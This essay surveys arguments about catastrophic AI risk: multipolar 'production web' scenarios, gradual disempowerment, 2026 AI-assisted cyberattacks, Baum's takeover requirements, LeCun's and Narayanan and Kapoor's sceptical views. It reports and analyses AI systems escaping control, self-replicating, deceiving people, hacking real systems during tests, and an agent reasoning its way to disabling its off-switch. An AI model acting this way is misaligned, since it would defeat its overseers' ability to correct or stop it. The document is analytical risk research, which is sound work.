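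The reply is that the cult failed because it lacked competence, which a good enough assistant would supply. Defenders may also be too slow. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. These points counter the claim that mass killing must stay difficult, but they don't show that AI will make it easy. Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

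His remedy is also hard to accept. He writes that general protection against black balls of this kind would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. A government with that power could do enormous harm itself. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Like nonproliferation policies for AI models, such measures would reduce n without watching everybody, but only for dangers people have already identified.

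### Competition that no company can stop

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, a great many people each do something slightly harmful for an ordinary reason, such as money or convenience, and the harms add up to devastation. His example is a much more severe version of global warming. The apocalyptic residual is irrelevant here because nobody has to want destruction.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to companies that use AI. A *multipolar* scenario has many powerful actors instead of one dominant AI system. In his main story, software companies sell an assistant that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their departments, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated firms start trading mostly with one another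 because human partners are slow. Together they form a "production web" that can mine, build and manufacture without any outside company.

For a long time people benefit. Goods are cheap, workers who lose their jobs get generous payments, and courts can find no harm to consumers. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time people understand that the web is not serving their long-term interests, they depend on it and cannot shut it down. It eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need and machines do not.

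Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. Likewise, shutting down or correcting one company's AI would leave room for its competitors, so Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

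Other AI researchers objected that the story still depends on disobedient AI. If a company's automated chief executive really served the shareholders, it would warn them that the water was running out. Honest AI advisers would give governments the same warning, and their leaders would not want to die either. Critch answered that people can lose control through instructions they freely give. Regular board meetings slow the automated executive down, so the board cancels them to keep pace with rivals. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but none can arrange it. His critics replied that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they want is a standard example of misaligned AI.

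This disagreement is partly about words and partly about a factual question, which is how much a company gains by removing people from its decisions. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal in size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 5% a year, while the other hands everything to AI and grows by 6%. After fifty years, the group run by people still has 38% of the combined total. If the automated group grows by 15% a year instead, the group run by people is left with about 1%. If the gap is small, taxes or regulation could easily protect human control, and Critch's story looks weak. If it is large, any country that insisted on human control would give up a lot of economic growth. Nobody knows how large the gap will be for AI systems that can do every job in a company.

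### Losing influence by degrees

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to states and culture. They think large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but at least as much because institutions depend on human work. Employers have had to pay people, who then spend the money on what they want, and wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even some autocrats a reason to educate their subjects.

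If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions lose those reasons to look after people, and people's deliberate control over institutions weakens too. A strike achieves little when the employer can run the factory without the strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens' consent less. States that live on oil revenue are an imperfect precedent. Many are autocracies that tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so losing the need for taxpayers does not by itself destroy representation.

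People could lose their influence while living comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people get richer but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The researchers count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people remain alive and well fed, though not everyone would agree.

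*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. In the decisive case, a superintelligent system abruptly causes a large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently cripples it. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock, which a healthy society would have survived, causes a collapse with no recovery. This can happen without any AI system seizing control. The disruptions might include manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic upheaval.

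Gradual disempowerment, like the accumulative case, happens step by step, but it needs no final collapse. A plague engineered with an AI assistant's help would be as sudden as any takeover, yet a person would have caused it. People who reject scenarios of AI takeover therefore have not ruled out a sudden catastrophe.

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because almost any bad news about AI could count as another step towards collapse, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how much damage would be critical. It would be easier to test if it predicted which institutions would weaken, by how much and by when.

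Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader complaint that both gradual accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would restrain it. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have historically organised in response to new technologies, fought over them and changed their course. In 2023, for example, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI.

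Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this when they ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that losses in one area weaken resistance in others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The screenwriters won partly because the studios still needed them. If that reply is right, resistance works best early, before people have lost the ability to withhold anything valuable. Resistance could still succeed, because voters and governments still have a great deal of power and may see the problem coming. Jedlička's alternative is that fear of advanced AI could itself set off major social conflict, so more outcomes are possible than the gradual accounts allow, some of them violent.

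### The attacks of autumn 2026

The production web is still hypothetical, but one kind of diffusion became visible in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals and spies the company caught using its models over the previous eight months. Some worked alone and attacked many victims, in campaigns that the company estimates would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, an attacker broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. People still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers could do but not how common such attacks were.

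On 24 November the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It explained that attackers had taken tools meant for testing an organisation's own defences and "combined [them] with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers supply illicit access to commercial models, which the companies can cut off when they discover it. Nobody can recall the open models, though they lag behind the best commercial ones.

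The testing tools can be just as hard to recall. The one that most concerned the NCSC, Artex, came out in July as open-source software, which anyone may copy. Attackers were misusing it by August at the latest. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which summarises another outlet's reporting, Artex disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub on 8 October. A count up to late November found 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet, 7,596 of them first seen after the removal. Some belonged to security researchers, and a panel may be older than its first sighting, but taking down the original clearly did not stop people from using copies.

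In terms of Bostrom's argument, the number of capable attackers was rising while the harm each could do had changed much less. The NCSC stressed in its post, as Martin reports, that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point on 3 November, when he warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. Martin (2026) adds, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not at that time seen exploitation increase in step with the number of weaknesses being found. Three weeks later the agency dated a rise in AI-assisted attacks back to September, so either the pattern had only just become clear or the two statements measured different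 things. On 1 December the agency published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, and its assessment of the autumn's tools may not hold for later ones.

The American Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) followed with a warning on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments, police and operators of critical infrastructure. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI called these campaigns "SI-enabled" because a presidential order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" for what they previously called "artificial intelligence". The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no count of incidents, so its warning cannot support an estimate of the damage.

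These attacks show that AI systems following human instructions can spread harmful abilities widely within months, and that removing the source may come too late. But a growing number of extortionists or spies is poor evidence of how many people would attempt mass killing, for example by releasing a plague, because extortionists want victims who can pay and spies usually want to stay unnoticed. Organisations can also fix the familiar weaknesses that these attackers exploit. Computer crime alone would meet Bostrom's threshold only if it halved the world's output and kept it there for more than a decade.

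The attacks also bear on the argument about competition, though more weakly. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments. An organisation that waits for a person to approve each defensive step may lose to an automated attack. The FBI is therefore advising defenders to let machines make some decisions for the reason Critch gave, that rivals have become faster, and to keep people in charge of the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

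## The case that language models do not lead to this danger

People used language models as tools in the attacks of autumn 2026, and some computer scientists doubt that such models could ever be anything else. They make three claims that are easily confused. First, language models lack abilities that a takeover would need. Second, training a model to predict the next piece of text, which is how language models are made, cannot supply those abilities. Third, language models have no drives of their own, such as a drive to stay alive, so even a very able one would not try to escape or seize anything. A single model with the missing abilities would disprove the first claim, but the third could be true however able a model is.

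### Seven things a takeover would need

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared the models of 2023 and early 2024 with what a takeover would require. Seth Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. By a takeover he means that AI systems control the world so completely that people cannot shut them down. From earlier writing on the subject, chiefly Bostrom's, he drew up a list of six abilities and one kind of motive, and he expressed the risk as a product:

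R = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe, given that ability).

The first factor depends on the six abilities and the second on the system's goals. Some sceptics argue that the first factor is tiny because the abilities are weak, and others that the second is tiny because the drives are missing. Because the factors multiply, the product is tiny if either group is right.

*Intelligence amplification*, the first item on the list, means that a system raises its own abilities by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code. Baum found experiments in which models wrote practice problems and improved by training on the answers, but only in narrow fields such as coding. He would have worried much more if existing models were doing most of the leading research on new ones. Models have moved towards that point without clearly reaching it. In October 2026 Decrypt reported, in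 *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later, according to The News International, the laboratory's chief called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement.

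Baum considered *strategising*, or planning towards distant goals against intelligent opposition, arguably the most important ability, and models were bad at it. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, it wrote "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed. Today's models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This requires planning, noticing failures and changing course, so the claim that language models cannot plan is out of date. But these software tasks have no opponent, and a long contest with alert human opponents would be a harder test.

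*Social manipulation* was already a relative strength. GPT-4 had persuaded a human worker to solve an anti-robot puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert influence, which a system that had to hide its aims would rely on, seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that argued covertly against users' opinions on an economic policy moved them by 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21.

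On *hacking*, Baum distinguished between a person who uses a model as a tool and a system that carries out attacks by itself for its own ends. He thought models needed further abilities to do the latter. The attack on Hugging Face showed that they now have at least some of those abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

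The change has been greatest in *technology research*. In 2024 Baum could describe models as unreliable assistants to human scientists. Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days because it made up results. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions, as Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). In November three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

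Language models now do more than help with research that people lead. But while mathematics needs no laboratory, the technology Baum had in mind was for surveillance and war, and somebody has to build and test it. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists and concluded that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

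For *economic productivity*, Baum doubted that models prone to making things up could run a whole economy, and he noted that their developers were losing money. A population of copies would need to earn only enough to pay for its computers, which is much easier than running an economy without people. AI is still a long way from doing the latter. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

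The last item is *dangerous goals*, which Baum read in two ways. Training rewards a language model for choosing the right next token (a word or part of a word), so an extremely able one might take over the world's resources in order to choose tokens better. Alternatively, a model that knows only patterns in text may have no notion of a world to take over. The first reading is weak. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts well, but that does not mean the finished model will pursue better prediction, just as evolution favoured people who left many descendants without making everyone want as many as possible. The second reading, as Baum noticed, would not make a model safe once it was able to take over the world, because a model with that ability would probably have some notion of the world. The two factors in his formula, abilities and goals, are therefore linked, and progress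 in the abilities removes one reason to think the goals would be safe.

Baum concluded that the models of his time fell well short and that their chance of being able to take over was low, perhaps very low. He would not call it zero, because models might have undiscovered abilities or be concealing some, and the list itself might be wrong. He suggested that the risk from later models may rise with their size and then plateau at an unknown level. Good training text was projected to run out by 2026, which might have held later models back, but progress has continued.

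Baum advised concentrating on the other problems that language models cause while watching for warning signs, above all increases in the abilities on his list. A significant change could justify measures as strong as halting further research until the danger is resolved. By that standard his reassuring conclusion is out of date, because models have advanced a great deal in at least strategising, hacking and research. Baum set no thresholds, so it is impossible to say whether they have advanced far enough to justify such strong measures, and both people who warn of the danger and people who dismiss it can claim that his list supports them.

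The list also includes abilities that uncontrolled spread would not require. Copies that rented servers with money earned by fraud would need some ability to plan and hack. They would not have to invent anything or outwit a government to spread beyond recall, so a model could fail Baum's test for takeover and still be able to proliferate.

### Learning from the prompt

Baum was reluctant to rule out this danger from later models, partly because language models had surprised people. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, so a dangerous one might appear without warning.

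Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that apparently emergent abilities come from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, such as from a few worked examples, without any change to its weights. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that in-context learning need not improve in sudden jumps as models grow. If it does explain these abilities, there is less reason to expect dangerous ones to appear unexpectedly.

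An early version of the paper describes more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks with 18 models, the largest of which had 175 billion weights. To see what models could do without in-context learning, Lu and colleagues gave them tasks without worked examples and included models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They found little beyond memory and a good command of language. For example, earlier researchers had credited models with knowledge of social situations because the models could answer questions about them, but Lu and colleagues attributed those answers to in-context learning.

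The University of Bath claimed much more in its publicity than the experiments had shown. It announced in *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) that language models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful in the same announcement, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence did not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills linked to particular threats. The university repeated the broad claim the following February in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025).

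That claim did not follow, even if every experiment was sound, because the source of an ability does not determine how much harm it can do. A model that can break into a computer when its prompt contains the right instructions still has that ability, and an attacker will write the instructions. An agent also adds to its own prompt as it works, because its software feeds back the result of every action. In-context learning then lets the agent adapt to an unfamiliar machine.

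Tests on existing models also could not show what different training would produce. In September 2024, a month after the announcement, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. The proofs of 2026 showed that the university's forecast about complex reasoning was wrong. The narrower finding may still be right about the models that Lu and colleagues tested, and it is still a good reason not to treat every new ability as a mysterious leap.

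### LeCun's argument about planning

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that this could happen within five to ten years, probably with a different design.

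What language models lack, in his view, is a *world model*. This is a component that takes the state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that would result:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

A system with a good world model can try out sequences of actions internally and choose one that leads to its goal, even in a situation it has never met. LeCun says a pure language model doesn't search this way. It produces one token after another, and developers have to train it for the situations it will face. They can't cover every situation, which is why a model that seems brilliant can fail at something elementary.

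LeCun also doubts that predicting raw data could produce a world model. A language has a finite number of words, so a model can assign each one a probability of coming next. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because too much of the detail is unpredictable. Scientists avoid this problem by ignoring detail. For example, they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that learn which details to ignore and predict what remains.

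As evidence, he usually cites computers' continuing struggles with the physical world. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that at a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training. He also said that a system that acts in the real or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise nobody could be sure that it would behave safely.

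The physical part of this argument has held up best, though not perfectly. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, and reported the results in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A factory owner would want a far higher success rate, but a model with no grasp of physical cause and effect should have succeeded far less often.

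LeCun's claims about planning have fared worse. As late as May 2026, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) summarised his thesis as the claim that language models cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions. That month, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture. Digital Watch also reports his complaint that language models use a fixed amount of computation on every response, however hard the question. This is no longer true of models that reason for longer on harder problems. By October he was making exceptions for mathematics and software development. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul that outside those two fields, present AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge.

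An AI system would not need physical skill to copy itself from one computer to another. That skill would matter later, if the copies had to keep power stations and chip factories running without people. LeCun's strongest evidence is therefore relevant to whether machines could replace humanity, but much less relevant to whether they could spread. The separate objection that large models need data centres applies more directly to spread.

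LeCun can reply that the systems now working on mathematics and software are not the ones he was criticising. He says models that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", and calls this method a primitive form of search. That may well be right, but it makes his claim less reassuring, because companies sell whatever works, whether or not it is a pure LLM. Baum had already suggested that language models might contribute to takeover risk mainly as parts of larger systems, with other components supplying what they lacked.

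In Seoul, LeCun also called AI takeover science fiction and said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) records Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer, calling "superintelligence" science fiction too. The label adds little to the case against the danger. A better reason is LeCun's expectation that AI will improve gradually and in many fields at once, which would leave people time to react.

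### Intelligence without drives

Getting better at mathematics does not refute the claim that language models have no drives. LeCun has long argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* summarises his example that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He argues that humans evolved an urge to dominate because they are social animals, and that machines have no such history. He expects AI systems to become better than people at solving individual problems, but says "we will still be their boss".

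Francis Heylighen argues from biology in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (2026) that a language model has no stake in being switched on. An organism must constantly rebuild itself or die, so food is good for it and injury is bad, and feelings evolved to track the difference. A language model, he says, does nothing to maintain itself, so nothing is good or bad for it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly treats stories about an AI's will to survive as revealing more about ourselves than about language models.

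One reply, which Bengio suggested on the World Economic Forum podcast, is that models may pick up human drives, including the wish not to die, because the main part of their training teaches them to imitate people. They could then have drives that evolution produced in humans, without having evolved themselves. Another reply is that if a model copies itself onto someone's computer, it may not matter much to the owner whether the model is imitating self-preservation or has it in some deeper sense.

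The other reply, Bengio's point about subgoals, does not depend on the agent having a drive. Staying switched on or gaining computing power is a means to almost any goal, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its job if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20% chance that its operator switches it off first. Its chance of success is 72%. If it could disable the switch, at a 5% risk of ruining the job, its chance would rise to about 86%. An agent that always takes the action most likely to succeed would disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death. But the designer can change this calculation by making the agent count ignoring a switch-off as failure. Disabling the switch would then give it a 68% chance of success, compared with 72% if it left the switch alone.

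The argument shows that some goals make resistance useful, but not how many of the goals developers actually give their systems are like that. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep their options open. He did not find a general tendency to gather resources, and thought the result gave at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) goes further and argues that the concept is too unclear to have made meaningful predictions. It quotes Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair". It is also not easy to establish from the armchair that those dangers are absent, and LeCun's argument from evolution is an armchair argument.

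LeCun's most recent answer relies less on missing drives than on engineering. In an interview published on 1 October he said of the agents in the Hugging Face incident that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, and that such incidents were "totally preventable", as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports. In Seoul he accepted that people can trick language models into ignoring their restrictions and that further training alone can hardly constrain them completely, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). He expects future "objective-driven" systems to check safety limits before they act. In symbols, such a system would choose its actions a₁, …, aₙ so as to

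minimise C(sₙ), subject to g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t.

Here C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and g is positive whenever a state breaks a safety rule. LeCun admits that building this is hard but regards it as an engineering problem. He compares AI favourably with jet aircraft, which people also had to learn to make safe.

LeCun's proposed replacement for language models, if it worked, would improve on training a model and hoping it behaves well. But companies now use language models as agents, which LeCun's own account implies they cannot fully control. The argument about means also applies most directly to the kind of system he proposes, because a planner that searches for the best route to a goal will use any route its safety rules fail to exclude, including acquiring more computers if that helps. Its safety depends on whether the designers wrote the right rules and whether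 its world model correctly predicts when an action would break one. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would keep the world model and leave out the goal.

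## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

LeCun and Bengio both hope to make AI safe by designing it differently. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put more trust in safeguards outside the AI system, such as companies' limits on what it may access and possible targets' own defences. They made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

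Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, by which they mean a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They think it is a mistake to see AI as something like a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They forecast a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but decline to guess what comes after it. They leave out military AI, which they regard as a real concern. Some of the scenarios they dispute begin about where their forecast stops.

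### Why they expect adoption to take decades

The forecast depends on separating three stages. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the large language model. *Application* turns the method into a product. *Adoption* happens when people and organisations change how they work to use the product. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which led to AI coding tools, which let individuals make simple apps for themselves.

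Adoption in this sense takes much longer than making a product available. A model's weights can reach a million computers within weeks, while a hospital may need years to work out how to use the model safely.

The main precedent is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also required them to hire, train and manage workers differently. They could learn to do this only by trying it, industry by industry.

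Progress is also slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because their developers had to test them on real roads. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace. For such reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests remembered knowledge, so the score is little evidence of whether GPT-4 could practise law.

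People who expect faster change point out that 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology. If 40% of workers use AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, AI plays a part in only 1% of working hours. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, describes the uptake of generative AI as normal, "boring even", in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

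Agents are harder to reconcile with this view. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). OpenAI's competing agents can send email and buy things through accounts a user connects. Opening an account is not the same as relying on an agent every day, so the reply about intensity still applies. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a system to prove itself on minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with consequential ones, and many users seem willing to give agents access to their email and money much sooner than that.

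Adoption may be slow now and speed up later. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound, since exponential growth also looks gradual at the start. Narayanan and Kapoor would not base their case on one slow year either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 seemed to have won them supporters, because their argument does not depend on how good any one model is.

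The more serious gap concerns people and systems that don't need to wait for institutions. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the normal-technology argument about jobs, because American growth and unemployment looked ordinary, but not the one about safety. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They said their case on misuse had always depended on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

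Factories had to be redesigned to make full use of electricity, but an AI system could copy itself onto rented or stolen computers without any such change. So although the history of electricity is good evidence about how soon AI will transform offices and hospitals, it gives no reason to think that escaped copies would spread slowly.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the forecast on different grounds. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group predicted that within 2–10 years AI would enter a loop of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The resulting models would be so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. The group has since moved its predicted dates earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, it wrote that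 AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that their view would hold however fast invention became, because application and adoption would still take time. They also expected AI to take over AI research gradually, as it had already begun to do. Narayanan was more guarded in a July 2026 conference talk, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* He called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. He may well be right about employment, but that leaves open what a much more capable system could do without anyone choosing to use it.

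Kapoor and Narayanan are now trying to measure this. With Rishi Bommasani they founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and announced it on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They think AI is advancing rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check and falling behind on open-ended ones. In their first tests, leading agents carried out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

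This fits AI's success in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. It is weaker evidence against recursive self-improvement, because much AI research is also easy to check. An engineer can measure whether a new method trains a model more cheaply, even if the agent that found it couldn't write a decent paper about it. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve, so its view could be publicly proven wrong.

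### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors did before technology, but knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they doubt that it will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI.

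Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems power, and powerful systems then escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will get power whatever anyone does, so they put their hopes in *alignment*, which means making a system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing indefinitely, but they would intervene at the first step by denying capable systems the power to do catastrophic harm.

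Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beats professional canvassers at raising donations challenges the second prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar experiment, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. They would need a test that persuades people to do something they regret, which is hard to run ethically. The new finding doesn't refute the prediction as stated, but the prediction seems less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

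A larger difficulty is that a capable system might get power that nobody gave it. A system that can break into computers can use them without permission, and METR's threat model assumes agents that fund themselves through fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor reply first that companies would weed out such systems. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

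Testing catches systems that are not capable enough to behave well when someone is watching, but a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already deceive people to some extent, but they call deception an engineering problem. Better AI makes deception easier to detect, and developers can also examine a model's inner workings, though how much that helps depends on how well they learn to interpret them.

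Neither reply helps once a system has escaped its developer's control, because it no longer has to satisfy an employer or submit to inspection. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) treats an agent that "escapes" and copies itself as a case of misalignment. It places the main defence outside the AI system, in secure infrastructure and good cybersecurity. Its answer to self-replication therefore depends on how well those defences work.

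The commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) gives a looser version of this answer in *Some of All Fears*. He can imagine escaped agents roaming the internet, scamming people for money to buy computing time and spreading like kudzu, an invasive vine. He doubts that they would have plans of their own, or that people would have no recourse if they did. Kudzu is a nuisance that people have never managed to get rid of, so on his view AI could become impossible to remove and still not cause a catastrophe.

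### Many safeguards, and what happened in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor see many options between relying on alignment and requiring a person to approve every action. Alignment leaves safety to the AI system, while constant approval gives up most of the benefit of automation. Monitors can alert a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers can halt a system that crosses a set limit. Under the security principle of *least privilege*, each system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that a mistake does less damage.

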